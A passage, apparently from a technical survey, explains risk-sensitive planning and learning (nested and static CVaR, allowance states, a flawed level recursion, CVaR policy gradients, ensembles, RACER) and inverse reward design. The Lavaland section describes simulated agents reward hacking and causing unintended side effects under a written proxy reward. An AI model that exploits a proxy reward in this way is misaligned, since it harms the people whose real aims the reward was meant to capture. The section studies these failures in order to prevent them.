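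A designer could offset the compounding by choosing a milder level for each step, but the right level depends on the length of the route. To match the static figures in the table, the level would have to be about 0.18 for two steps and 0.35 for ten. Nested risk also depends on when the agent learns the result of each step. If the robot learned both results at the end of a two-step route, the nested CVaR would fall from 200 to 110, although the distribution of the total cost would be the same.

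Nested CVaR can be less cautious than static CVaR. For the gamble in the earlier two-stage trip, nested CVaR is 48.8 and static CVaR is 49.4, because after a good first stage the nested measure uses a level of 0.45 and the static measure uses 0.389. Over longer runs with repeated hazards, however, the nested measure's caution can compound severely. In an extended version of their example, Gagne and Dayan describe a nested agent at α = 0.1 that accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5.

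Gagne and Dayan also compare three agents on a small grid above a lava pit. The reward is 3 for leaving the grid on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling into the lava. The agent is twice as likely to slip down a row when it moves right as when it moves left. At α = 0.18, an agent committed to its original plan heads right from every cell, even in the bottom row. An agent that resets its level at every step starts out to the right but turns back if it slips, and a nested agent heads for the left exit from the start. The committed agent's policy was computed with a method later found to be unreliable, so whether it is optimal on this grid would need a separate check.

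Entropic risk avoids the conflict if λ stays constant and there is no discounting, because applying it at each step then gives the same value as applying it once to the total. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) survey both ways of applying entropic risk and CVaR, and say that entropic risk is widely used mainly because it is mathematically tractable.

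### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

An owner who cares about whole trips needs static CVaR and can optimise it by giving the robot a memory. Bäuerle and Ott, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For a fixed threshold t, the planner only has to find the policy that minimises the expected overrun, the amount by which the total cost exceeds t.

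This inner problem is an ordinary MDP if the state includes the allowance b, which is t minus the cost so far. Let V(s, b) be the lowest expected overrun from state s with allowance b. At the end of the run, V is −b if b is negative and zero otherwise. Everywhere else, without discounting,

V(s, b) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b − c(s, a, s′)).

With a discount factor γ, the new allowance is (b − c)/γ and the right-hand side is multiplied by γ. The planner solves this recursion, then picks the starting allowance t that minimises t + V(s₀, t)/α, where s₀ is the starting state. For the two-stage trip, this gives the following results.

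| Starting allowance t | Best choice after a good first stage | t + V/α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | gamble | 49.4 |
| 3 | gamble | 51.5 |
| 6 | certain cost | 49.1 |
| 10 | certain cost | 52.2 |

The robot starts with an allowance of 6. After a good first stage it still has all 6, so the certain cost causes no overrun, while the gamble causes an expected overrun of 0.05 × 44 = 2.2. The robot keeps to its plan because it is still minimising the expected overrun, not calculating a new CVaR. The table also shows that the search over t can have more than one local minimum, here at 0 and 6. A search that started near 0 and only moved downhill would miss the better plan.

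Bäuerle and Ott prove that, under mild conditions, some optimal policy depends on the past only through the allowance. Wang and Chapman trace the general idea back at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility. They report that Bäuerle and Glauner extended the CVaR method in 2021 to spectral risk measures, also called distortion risk measures.

The resulting behaviour may still surprise the owner, because two robots in the same place with the same options can act differently if one has already lost more. If the first stage costs 200, the allowance falls to −194 and every further unit of cost adds one unit to the overrun. A robot that then faced the same choice between a certain 6 and the gamble would take the gamble, because the gamble's expected cost is only 2.5. Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticised the same dependence on past costs in agents that keep to an ambiguity-averse plan. An owner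 who finds this dependence unacceptable has a reason to reject static CVaR itself, since a better algorithm would not remove it.

A CVaR-optimal policy can also incur unnecessary cost after good luck. In an example by Bäuerle and Ott with α = 0.5, half of all runs reach a state with an unavoidable discounted cost of 0.4. In the other half, the agent can incur either no cost or an unnecessary cost of 0.2. Both policies have a CVaR of 0.4, because the unnecessary cost never enters the worse half of runs. Adding a small weight on the mean, as in the mixture that Petrik and Ghavamzadeh recommend, would break the tie in favour of the policy that avoids the unnecessary cost.

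The main practical drawback is the number of new states. If total costs are whole numbers up to 500, the planner may need several hundred copies of every original state. If total costs can take any value, the planner has to approximate the allowances with a grid, which introduces some error.

### A recursion over risk levels

Chow and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2015 by adding the current risk level, rather than the allowance, to the state. The level always lies between 0 and 1, however large the costs are, so a grid of levels is easy to set up. The method also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level in a single computation.

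It uses the dual form of CVaR, in which an opponent reweights the nominal probabilities. Suppose the current level is y. The opponent multiplies the probability of each next state s′ by a factor ξ(s′) between 0 and 1/y, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. The level in s′ then becomes y · ξ(s′). The proposed recursion is

V(s, y) = minₐ max over ξ of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · ξ(s′) · [c(s, a, s′) + V(s′, y · ξ(s′))].

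This works on the two-stage trip. The opponent multiplies the probability of a bad first stage by 1/0.45, or 2.22, and the probability of a good one by 0.864. The level after a good first stage becomes 0.45 × 0.864 = 0.389. At that level the robot takes the certain cost, and the CVaR is 49.1.

But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the recursion can fail. In their counterexample, restated in costs, a robot starts at a fork or on a road with equal probability. At the fork, it can accept a certain cost of 100 or take a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. On the road, it has no choice and incurs a cost of 90. At α = 0.5, the certain cost gives a CVaR of 100, because the worse half of runs all start at the fork. The gamble gives (0.2 × 150 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.5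 = 114. The lowest possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the recursion returns 96.

The following table shows the reweighted cost of each action for three of the weights that the opponent can put on the fork.

| Weight on the fork | Certain cost | Gamble | Lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

A robot has to choose one action at the fork, and the opponent then picks the worst weight for that action. The worst case is 100 for the certain cost and 114 for the gamble. In the recursion, the robot can choose its action after learning the new level, which reveals the weight. It can then pick the action with the lower figure in each row, so the opponent can get at most 96. The recursion therefore computes a maximum of minima, which can be lower than the minimum of maxima in the true problem.

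This calculation uses no approximation, so a finer grid of levels cannot remove the error. The error can also lead to the wrong policy. The two actions tie at a weight of 0.6, and a planner that broke the tie in favour of the gamble would give the robot a CVaR of 114. The recursion is exact, however, for a fixed policy that ignores the risk level, because it then involves no choice of action that could be made in the wrong order. Hau and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed the problem because the recursion is exact for such policies.

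The error affected several later methods, including the Bayes-adaptive planner of Rigter and colleagues, which extended the recursion without a proof. The simulated results for that planner and for the method of Chow and colleagues are still valid measurements of how particular policies performed, but the claims that these methods find the best policy do not hold. The error does not affect the theorem that equates CVaR with a budget for model errors, because that theorem concerns a fixed policy.

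Hau and colleagues also examined entropic value at risk (EVaR) and value at risk (VaR). A similar recursion for EVaR, proposed in 2022, gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Their correction fixes this, but it still fails when the planner has to choose the policy. For VaR, a recursion over levels does find the best policy. To keep the chance of exceeding some cost below α, the planner divides α among the possible next states, allowing a higher chance in some than in others. Unlike with CVaR, where the opponent chooses the division, the planner chooses both the division and the actions, and can do so in either order.

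### Why no level at the fork is consistent

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) show that when a policy depends on the risk level, the recursion never overestimates the true CVaR of its costs but can underestimate it, which is the dangerous error for a safety method.

The two figures agree exactly when the planner can assign a level to every point of every run so that three conditions all hold. The levels must reproduce the opponent's worst reweighting of whole runs. The probabilities at each step must still add up to 1 after the factors are applied. At each point, the policy must prescribe the action that the robot actually takes, given the level assigned there.

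These conditions conflict at the fork. The recursion's policy takes the certain cost at levels up to 0.6 and the gamble at higher levels. Its solution sets the level at the fork to 0.6, so the robot takes the certain cost. But the runs through the fork are the worst half of that robot's runs, so the opponent should double the fork's probability and raise the level there to 1, where the policy takes the gamble. No level fits both the robot's action and its true CVaR, and the recursion's figure for CVaR is 4 too low.

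Godbout and Durand also show that even a better algorithm could not produce one policy that is best for all starting levels. In a version of the example with three actions at the fork, a different action is best for each of the starting levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, yet the level at the fork is 0.5 in all three cases. A policy that depends only on the place and the current level must therefore be wrong for at least two of them. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each intended level of caution.

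That advice applies to policies that depend on the risk level. The function V(s, b) in Bäuerle and Ott's method does not contain α, so the planner can use one table of values over states and allowances for every starting risk level. For each α, it only has to search the table again for the best starting allowance.

### A Bellman operator that charges for each step

The allowance method has a further difficulty when runs have no natural end. Value iteration improves its guess in repeated sweeps, each of which applies a rule called the Bellman operator. In Bäuerle and Ott's version for discounted costs, this operator contains no cost for individual steps, since the overrun appears only at the end. Each sweep multiplies the guess by γ and adds nothing, so any bounded starting guess shrinks to zero, which gives no information about the best policy. The true function V is unbounded, because a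 very negative allowance already implies a very large overrun, and value iteration converges to V only from guesses of a special form.

In February 2026, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, proposed an operator without this defect. They subtract the overrun that has already occurred, so that the value function measures only the additional overrun still to come. In terms of costs, each step then has the charge

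k = max(c − b, 0) − max(−b, 0).

If the allowance is positive, this is the part of the step's cost that exceeds it. If the allowance is used up, k is the full cost of the step. With D(s, b) as the lowest expected additional overrun, the new equation is

D(s, b) = minₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [k + γ · D(s′, (b − c)/γ)].

The charges along a run add up to the same overrun as before, so the best policy does not change. But D is bounded by the largest possible discounted total cost, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, starting from any bounded guess. The planner can also limit b to a finite range without losing accuracy.

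Muni and colleagues also give a guarantee for grids of allowances. If neighbouring allowances differ by Δ, the CVaR of the computed policy is within γΔ / ((1 − γ)α) of the best possible. This guarantee can be loose. For example, if a step costs at most 10 and γ = 0.95, the discounted total is at most 200. A grid of about 5,000 allowances from −200 to 200 then has a spacing of 0.08, and at α = 0.1 the CVaR is only guaranteed to be within 15.2 of the best possible. The planner can check the actual error by rounding allowances up in one computation and down in another, since the true optimum lies between the two results.

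In their test, a simulated robot crossed a grid with craters. Each move carried a penalty of 1, entering a crater carried a penalty of 10, and moves sometimes went in an unintended direction. They computed policies for levels of α from 0.01 to 1 and ran each one 10,000 times. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters, and at about 0.5 to 0.6 it switched from a corridor at the bottom of the map to a longer, safer route. At small α, the cautious policies had a better CVaR than the risk-neutral one. The experiment used tables of values on a small map, so it does not show how well the operator works with neural networks. Discounting also makes a crater late in the trip count less than one at the start, which an owner might not want.

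*Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chávez and Li, April 2026) derives a similar recursion for a wider class of measures. The class includes any risk measure that can be written as the minimum, over some parameters, of the expected disutility of the total cost. The recursion assigns each step the increase in disutility that it causes, and some optimal policy depends on the past only through the cost so far and does not randomise. The paper also bounds the number of samples needed when the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities. The general bound grows with the square of the disutility function's steepness. For CVaR the steepness is 1/α, so the bound is 100 times higher at α = 0.01 than at α = 0.1.

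### Which procedures find the best policy

The successful methods for static measures minimise over both policies and a second quantity, such as the starting allowance. Swapping the order of two minimisations does not change the result. The recursion over levels for CVaR instead swaps the order of a minimum and a maximum, which is not valid in general.

| Risk measure | What the planner adds to the state | Figure for a fixed policy | Best policy |
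|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | nothing | correct | correct |
| Entropic risk, no discounting | nothing | correct | correct |
| Nested CVaR | nothing | correct | correct |
| Static CVaR | remaining allowance | correct | correct |
| Static CVaR | risk level | correct if the policy ignores the level | can be wrong |
| Static EVaR | cost so far | correct | correct |
| Static EVaR | risk level, as corrected in 2023 | correct | can be wrong |
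| VaR | risk level | correct | correct |

"Correct" refers to the exact equations, before a grid introduces any error. The entry for nested CVaR means that the recursion minimises nested CVaR, but the resulting policy may be far from the best one for static CVaR. For VaR, a planner can also use a running threshold instead of the level, as *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) does.

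When there is no discounting, EVaR is simpler to optimize. It is the minimum over λ of the certainty equivalent plus ln(1/α)/λ, so the planner can solve the exponential-utility recursion for each value of λ and keep the policy with the lowest result, without adding a state variable. An owner who wants a static measure but lacks the computing power for a large grid of allowances could therefore use EVaR and choose a new level α for it.

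## Learning a cautious policy from experience

A reinforcement learner has no transition probabilities to plan with, so it must learn its policy from runs, either its own or those in a stored dataset. This is especially hard for a cautious learner because the runs it most needs to learn from, those with the worst outcomes, are the rarest. Outside a simulator, each of these runs also means a real breakdown or a lost robot.

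### Adjusting a policy on its worst runs

A policy gradient method starts with a policy that gives each action a probability and has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The learner runs the policy many times, then changes θ to make the actions from good runs more likely and those from bad runs less likely. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor adapted this method to conditional value at risk (CVaR) in 2015. Their learner runs the policy N times, keeps the fraction α of runs with the highest costs, and computes

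g = (1/αN) · Σᵢ (Zᵢ − v) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The first sum covers only the kept runs. Zᵢ is the total cost of run i, v is the value at risk (VaR) at level α, and ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes an action more likely. Moving θ a small step opposite to g lowers the CVaR.

Suppose the robot has so far nearly always crossed the unfamiliar ground, and it learns from 400 runs at α = 0.05. On average, these include 4 losses, 12 breakdowns and 24 delays. The learner keeps the 20 worst runs, which are the losses, the breakdowns and 4 of the delays. Since v is 15, a loss has a weight of 195, a breakdown 35 and a delay 0. The other 380 runs have no effect on the update, which makes crossing less likely. At α = 0.01, the learner would keep only 4 runs.

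### Successful runs that never count

If a robot has only two routes, it must take the detour more often when it crosses less often. Most problems offer other ways to avoid a risk, including doing nothing. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to a limit of 32. The short path goes through a zone where, in 20 per cent of runs, a guard deducts an average of 32 points. A longer path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at level 0.05.

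The standard CVaR method learned to avoid the guard by never reaching the target, which loses 32 points every time. Early in training, up to half of its runs reached the target by the long path, but these runs did not influence the policy because none was among the worst 5 per cent.

Once all the runs the learner keeps have the same cost, every Zᵢ − v is zero and so is g, so the update leaves the policy unchanged. Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They prove that if a fraction β of a policy's runs share the same worst result, and β is larger than α, the chance that the learner escapes this state within n updates is at most n · exp(−2N(β − α)²). With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and 400 runs per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in 70 million.

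Their method, CeSoR, makes two changes. The level starts at 1 and falls to its target over the first 80 per cent of training, so successful runs also count early on. A sampler learns which conditions lead to the worst runs and generates more of them. If it raises the share of runs with a guard from 20 to 40 per cent, the learner halves the weight of each of those runs and multiplies the weight of the others by 4/3, to reflect the original odds. In practice, CeSoR keeps the weights between 1/5 and 5, which can leave some extra emphasis on the hardest conditions.

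| Method | Mean reward in the maze | CVaR at 0.05 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR needed both changes, because the learner settled on the short path with the gradual level alone and never learned to reach the target with the sampler alone. In a simulated driving task where the car ahead occasionally braked hard, CeSoR's CVaR cost at level 0.01 was 28 per cent lower than that of the other two methods. The standard CVaR method did worse there than the risk-neutral one, even on CVaR.

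However, the designer has to specify which conditions the sampler can vary, and be able to control them. The sampler can produce more guards, but not a motor fire that nobody put in the simulator. Training in the maze took 250 updates of 400 runs each, or 100,000 runs. If a real robot had a 1 per cent chance of being lost on each run, the same training would lose about 1,000 robots.

### Keeping every run

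Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, point out another weakness of CeSoR. A learner that starts out risk-neutral may get stuck at the best risk-neutral policy if the best cautious policy is very different. Their method uses every run but caps the good returns. In terms of costs, it raises any cost below a threshold t to t and minimises the average. They prove that this gives the best CVaR policy if t is that policy's VaR. This agrees with the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, because the average adjusted cost is t + E[(Z − t)⁺].

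For the robot at α = 0.3, the right threshold is 16, as before, and with it the robot learns to take the detour. But the learner has to estimate the threshold from its current policy. If the robot crosses on more than about 78 per cent of its trips, its VaR is 10. At that threshold it behaves as if it were risk-neutral, so it would learn to cross even more and end up with a CVaR of 21.7 instead of the 16 it could have had.

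Mead and colleagues reduce this danger by starting the threshold near the result of a deliberately cautious policy and moving it gradually. They report better CVaR than the standard methods on a betting game, a driving map and guarded mazes. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization* offers another way to save data, by mixing a risk-neutral policy with a cautious one. According to Mead and colleagues, this mixture helps most when the two policies would act alike in much of the environment.

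### Learning the whole distribution of costs

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in its current form in 2017, estimates the full distribution of future costs for each action in each state, often as a list of quantiles. After each step, the learner moves its estimate toward the cost just incurred plus the distribution for the next state. It can then easily calculate a CVaR for every action. Several researchers adopted the obvious cautious rule of taking the action with the lowest CVaR in each state.

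Lim and Malik (2022) proved in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this rule can fail to optimise either static or nested risk. Their counterexamples can be restated with a robot that has two pumps, each with a 0.3 probability of failing. If both fail, the cost is 100. The owner wants a low CVaR at level 0.2.

| When the robot chooses | CVaR of relying on the pumps, as the rule computes it | Sure alternative | Choice under the rule |
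|---|---|---|---|
| After the main pump fails | 100 | 90 | pay 90 |
| Before departure | 45 | 90 | rely on the pumps |

In the first case, the rule fails to minimise static risk. A robot that pays 90 whenever the main pump fails does so on 30 per cent of trips, so its CVaR over whole trips is 90. Relying on the backup would reduce this to 45, because both pumps fail on only 9 per cent of trips. In the second case, the rule fails to minimise nested risk. Relying on the pumps has a nested CVaR of 100, so an agent minimising nested CVaR would pay the 90 instead. The rule therefore does not consistently minimise either kind of risk, even in problems where the best policy depends only on the current state.

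In Lim and Malik's correction, the learner tracks its remaining loss allowance and chooses the action with the lowest expected overrun. In the first case, the right allowance is zero. Relying on the backup gives an expected overrun of 30, compared with 90 for the sure alternative, so the robot correctly relies on the backup. In an option-trading task tested on the prices of ten large US companies from 2016 to 2019, the corrected learner had a better CVaR than the greedy rule, especially at low levels. In the video game Asterix, the greedy rule did worse than risk-neutral learning after 30 million steps, even on CVaR.

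The correction still stores only one distribution per state and action, although the right distribution can depend on the allowance. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that the correction covers only cases where the best policy can ignore past costs. Lim and Malik also did not settle whether learning converges to the right answer, and *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticised this gap.

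Distributional learning does not fix blindness to success either. Greenberg and colleagues trained a distributional learner with the greedy CVaR rule in the maze, and it scored −32 on both measures, the same as the standard CVaR policy gradient.

Recent work again puts the allowance in the state. Muni and colleagues turned their 2026 equation, which penalizes the overrun at each step, into a version of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from sampled transitions. They give conditions under which it converges, and one training run covers every level of α. They also note that most policy gradient methods for CVaR still search only among policies that ignore past costs, so they can miss the best one.

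### Disagreement as a sign of unfamiliar ground

A learned distribution of costs represents the randomness observed in the data. To also represent uncertainty due to limited data, many researchers train an ensemble of networks separately on the same task. The networks should agree where data are plentiful and differ where there are no data to constrain their predictions.

Suppose ten networks estimate the cost of crossing. Nine predict 10 for certain, and one predicts an even chance of 10 or 210.

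| Way of combining the predictions | Cost of crossing |
|---|---|
| Mean | 20 |
| Average of the ten CVaRs at 0.1 | 30 |
| CVaR at 0.1 of the pooled distribution | 110 |

Pooling the predictions before taking the CVaR gives the one pessimistic network much more weight, because its bad outcomes make up half of the tail. The pooled figure would also be 110 if all ten networks agreed on a 5 per cent chance of 210, so pooled CVaR does not distinguish disagreement between the networks from randomness in the outcome.

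This only helps if the networks disagree where failures are likely. There is some reason to expect disagreement in states missing from the data, but much less in familiar states where only the failure is missing. If the robot's first 100 crossings happen to be safe, all ten networks could learn to confidently predict no loss. The credal sets in the driving task of Löhr and colleagues handle this case better, because their width depends on the number of observations rather than on how differently the networks fit them.

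### Pessimism when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a stored dataset and cannot try anything new. It may build a model from the data and search for the best policy in that model. The search tends to find actions that look better in the model than they are, much as in the optimizer's curse, and the data often do not cover these actions. Offline methods therefore add pessimism. They may keep the policy close to the behaviour that produced the data, assign worse values to unfamiliar actions, or penalise actions for which an ensemble's predictions differ.

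*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) applies a single risk measure to both chance and ignorance. Its method, 1R2R, simulates short runs in an ensemble of learned models. At each step, it draws several possible next states from the ensemble and makes the bad ones more likely, as in the dual form of CVaR. The objective is therefore a nested risk. The policy learns from these pessimistic runs together with the real data.

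If the variations in cost from chance and from disagreement are both normally distributed, with standard deviations σ_A and σ_E, the penalty at level 0.1 is about 1.75 · √(σ_A² + σ_E²). A σ_E of 4 then adds 7 to the cost of an action with no randomness, but only about 1.1 when σ_A is 12. The method therefore penalises disagreement least where outcomes are already noisy. Rigter and colleagues suggest separate settings for the two sources as future work, especially where the estimates of either are poor.

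They tested the method on a simulated currency exchange and a simulated HIV treatment. All figures in the table are rewards, so higher is better.

| Method | Currency, CVaR at 0.1 | Currency, mean | HIV, CVaR at 0.1 | HIV, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with one model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
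| CODAC, an earlier cautious method | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO, pessimistic but risk-neutral | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

In the currency task, nearly all of the gain came from risk aversion and little from the ensemble. In the HIV task, the version with one model scored lower, but its results varied so much between training runs that the ensemble's contribution is uncertain. On simulated walking robots, the method did worse than several risk-neutral methods when the data mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. Rigter and colleagues also chose the method's settings by testing policies in the true environment, which someone with only a fixed dataset could not do.

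These results show that pessimism helps, but they don't show that the ensemble's models disagree in the situations where failures occur. Each model also predicts a normal distribution, which describes rare disasters poorly. The robot's crossing costs have a CVaR of 210 at level 0.01, but a normal distribution with the same mean and variance has a CVaR of about 69.

### Fast driving with fewer crashes

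In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast on rough ground. The system learned while driving, so it had to limit crashes during training as well as afterwards. An ensemble of networks predicts the distribution of future rewards and can represent a small, separate chance of disaster. The policy maximises the CVaR of the pooled predictions over the worst 10 per cent of outcomes (written as level 0.9). The car starts with a low speed limit, which rises only as far as the predicted CVaR improves. They also tested a training term that makes the networks less certain about actions beyond the current limit, rather than relying on disagreement between the networks to arise by itself.

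On a real figure-of-eight course, RACER crashed twice during training, both times at 2 metres per second or less. A standard risk-neutral learner, soft actor-critic (SAC), crashed four times, twice above that speed. RACER also ended up faster, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. Six crashes are too few to show that RACER is safer, since if both systems were equally prone to crashing, RACER would have two or fewer of the six crashes about a third of the time.

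The simulations give better evidence. Each method trained for 250,000 steps, and the table shows averages over five training runs.

| Method | Rollovers on flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers on bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a learned safety filter | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
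| RACER without the rising speed limit | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

When Stachowicz and Levine removed the treatment of epistemic uncertainty, about three quarters of the reduction in rollovers on flat ground remained, but the treatment prevented many of the rollovers that occurred without it. They suggest that caution also made the car faster because the networks used less of their capacity to model crashes. Performance fell sharply, however, when the policy was so cautious that it considered only the worst 5 per cent of outcomes or less.

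Just before one simulated rollover, only one network in the ensemble gave the failure a noticeable probability. The mean prediction stayed high, but the CVaR fell sharply. This is a good reason to pool the networks' predictions before taking the CVaR. It also shows a risk of relying on ensembles, since without that network, the remaining predictions would all have indicated that the car was safe.

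### When caution stops the learning

A learner that avoids a route stops collecting data about it, so an early run of bad luck can make it avoid a good route permanently. Suppose the owner can replace the robot, and the robot crosses until the average cost of its crossings exceeds 16, then always takes the detour. Crossing is the better choice, with a true average cost of 13.5. But one loss in the first 33 crossings, or one breakdown in the first 6, is enough to push the robot's average above 16. It abandons the better route at least 40 per cent of the time. A robot that underestimates the cost of crossing corrects its error, because it keeps crossing and gets more data.

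Caution makes the robot more likely to abandon the route wrongly. At a CVaR level of 0.7, crossing has a CVaR of 15 and is still the right choice, but the robot gives up after a loss in the first 47 crossings or a breakdown in the first 9. It wrongly abandons the route at least 53 per cent of the time. A penalty for ensemble disagreement can stop the robot from ever crossing, so the disagreement never shrinks.

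*Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019) proposes deliberate optimism during learning. The learner still looks for the policy with the best CVaR, but it makes its learned distributions more favourable to encourage exploration. Uncertainty about an action therefore makes the learner more likely to try it during training, whereas 1R2R avoids such actions. Both approaches can be sensible, since a crash in a simulator does almost no harm and 1R2R cannot collect more data anyway. But if an irreplaceable robot were learning on real ground, optimism would lead it to try the crossings it knows least about, which it might not survive.

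RACER takes a more cautious approach by raising the car's speed limit during training, so the car learns from slow crashes, which do little damage, before it risks fast ones. Stachowicz and Levine acknowledge that this requires a set of actions known to be safe, and that the method reduces failures without eliminating them. The car rolled over 69 times in simulation, which would be far too many for an owner with one fragile robot.

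The approach also depends on mild failures giving warning of severe ones. A robot could drive one metre into soft ground, measure how far its wheels sink, and back out. It would learn something about mud that deepens gradually, but nothing about a sinkhole in the middle.

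## When the agent does not know which outcomes count as failures

The simulated car that Löhr and colleagues tested knew how bad a crash would be but not how likely. An agent can also face the reverse problem, where it can predict exactly what will happen but does not know whether its owner would call it a failure. Suppose the robot's short route now crosses a bed of moss. The ground is firm and the robot will certainly arrive, but its wheels will flatten the moss. The moss could be a weed the owner wants gone or a rare plant she has grown for years. The cost function she wrote for the robot covers distance and grass but not moss.

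A robot that takes the written costs literally adds no cost for the moss, so it crosses at a cost of 10 instead of taking the detour at 16. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should instead treat the written function, which they call a proxy, as evidence about the function its designer intended. What the robot can infer from the proxy depends on the environment the designer had in mind when she wrote it.

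### What the written costs reveal

Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write functions that produce good behaviour in the environment where they test the robot. In terms of costs, the probability that a designer with intended costs w writes the function v is

P(v | w) = exp[−β · C(v, w)] / Σᵥ′ exp[−β · C(v′, w)],

where C(v, w) is the cost, by the designer's intended standard w, of the behaviour that v produces in the test environment. The sum runs over all the functions she could have written. The parameter β expresses how good she is at designing cost functions. The robot multiplies this probability by a prior P(w) to get its posterior, the updated distribution over intended costs.

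Suppose the test yard has a dirt path that costs 16 and a shortcut over grass that costs 10 plus the owner's true cost for damage to the grass. She can give the robot a grass cost of 0, in which case it crosses the grass, or 8, in which case it takes the dirt path. With β = 0.5, the probability that she chooses 8 is 99.9 per cent if her true cost is 20, but only 12 per cent if it is 2. If she chooses 8, that is therefore evidence for the higher true cost, with a likelihood ratio of about 8.

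The yard has no moss, so every value she might place on moss leads to the same behaviour there and the same total reward. The robot's belief about moss therefore stays at its prior, even if the written function includes a figure for moss, because the tests would have gone equally well with any other figure.

The denominator is hard to compute because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every function the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One includes only a random sample of possible functions. The other is based on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. This approximation treats the written function as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour the function produces in the test environment.

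### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The robot plans by sampling a set of cost functions from its posterior and choosing the trajectory with the lowest worst-case cost across them. For example, it might sample five functions that differ only in the cost they assign to flattening the moss.

| Cost of flattening the moss | Total cost of crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (a hated weed) | −10 | 16 |
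| −5 | 5 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 16 |
| 20 (a rare plant) | 30 | 16 |
| Mean | 10 | 16 |
| Worst case | 30 | 16 |

The worst-case robot takes the detour, while a robot that minimised the mean would cross.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two versions of this rule. One finds the worst function for the whole trajectory, and the other finds the worst function for each step separately. The second is more cautious, much as rectangular sets of transition models are in robust planning. It also protected the robot much better in their tests, which they attribute to the limited number of samples. Suppose each of three unfamiliar terrains has an independent 10 per cent chance of a heavy penalty in any one sample. Each terrain will almost certainly have the penalty in at least one of 50 samples, but the chance that any single sample penalises all three is only 5 per cent.

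### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method under four conditions on a simulated grid called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. Her training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps are 5 per cent lava, which she never considered.

| Condition | What the robot observes | Why the written reward fails |
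|---|---|---|
| Side effect | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | No test ever depended on the weight for lava |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with a reward fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target | The fitted reward gives lava an arbitrary value |
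| Classifier output | The same numbers, sorted into dirt, grass or target | The classifier can label lava as a target |

They measured how often the robot entered lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often did. The robot that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning avoided lava reliably in the first two conditions and did about as well with raw observations, although it had no indicator for lava. All the methods did much worse with classifier output. Once a classifier labels a lava cell as a target, the robot has little sign that the cell is unfamiliar.

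The design favours caution, because the unfamiliar terrain is always harmful and the measure counts only how often the robot enters it. A robot that avoided every new terrain would get a perfect score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also chose their planning rule after comparing several on the first two conditions, so the results on those conditions may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

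### Sampled rewards need a common zero

Hadfield-Menell said in a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast that his first attempt at risk-averse planning had failed completely, and that it took him a long time to find out why. Adding a constant to a reward function does not change the behaviour it produces or how well it fits the evidence, so each sampled function includes an arbitrary constant. These constants can determine which function counts as the worst.

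Suppose the robot in the moss example has only two samples, one in which the moss is worthless and one in which it is rare.

| Sampled function | Crossing | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Moss worthless | 10 | 16 |
| Moss rare | 30 | 16 |
| Worst case | 30 | 16 |
| Moss worthless, plus a constant of 100 | 110 | 116 |
| Worst case with the constant | 110 | 116 |

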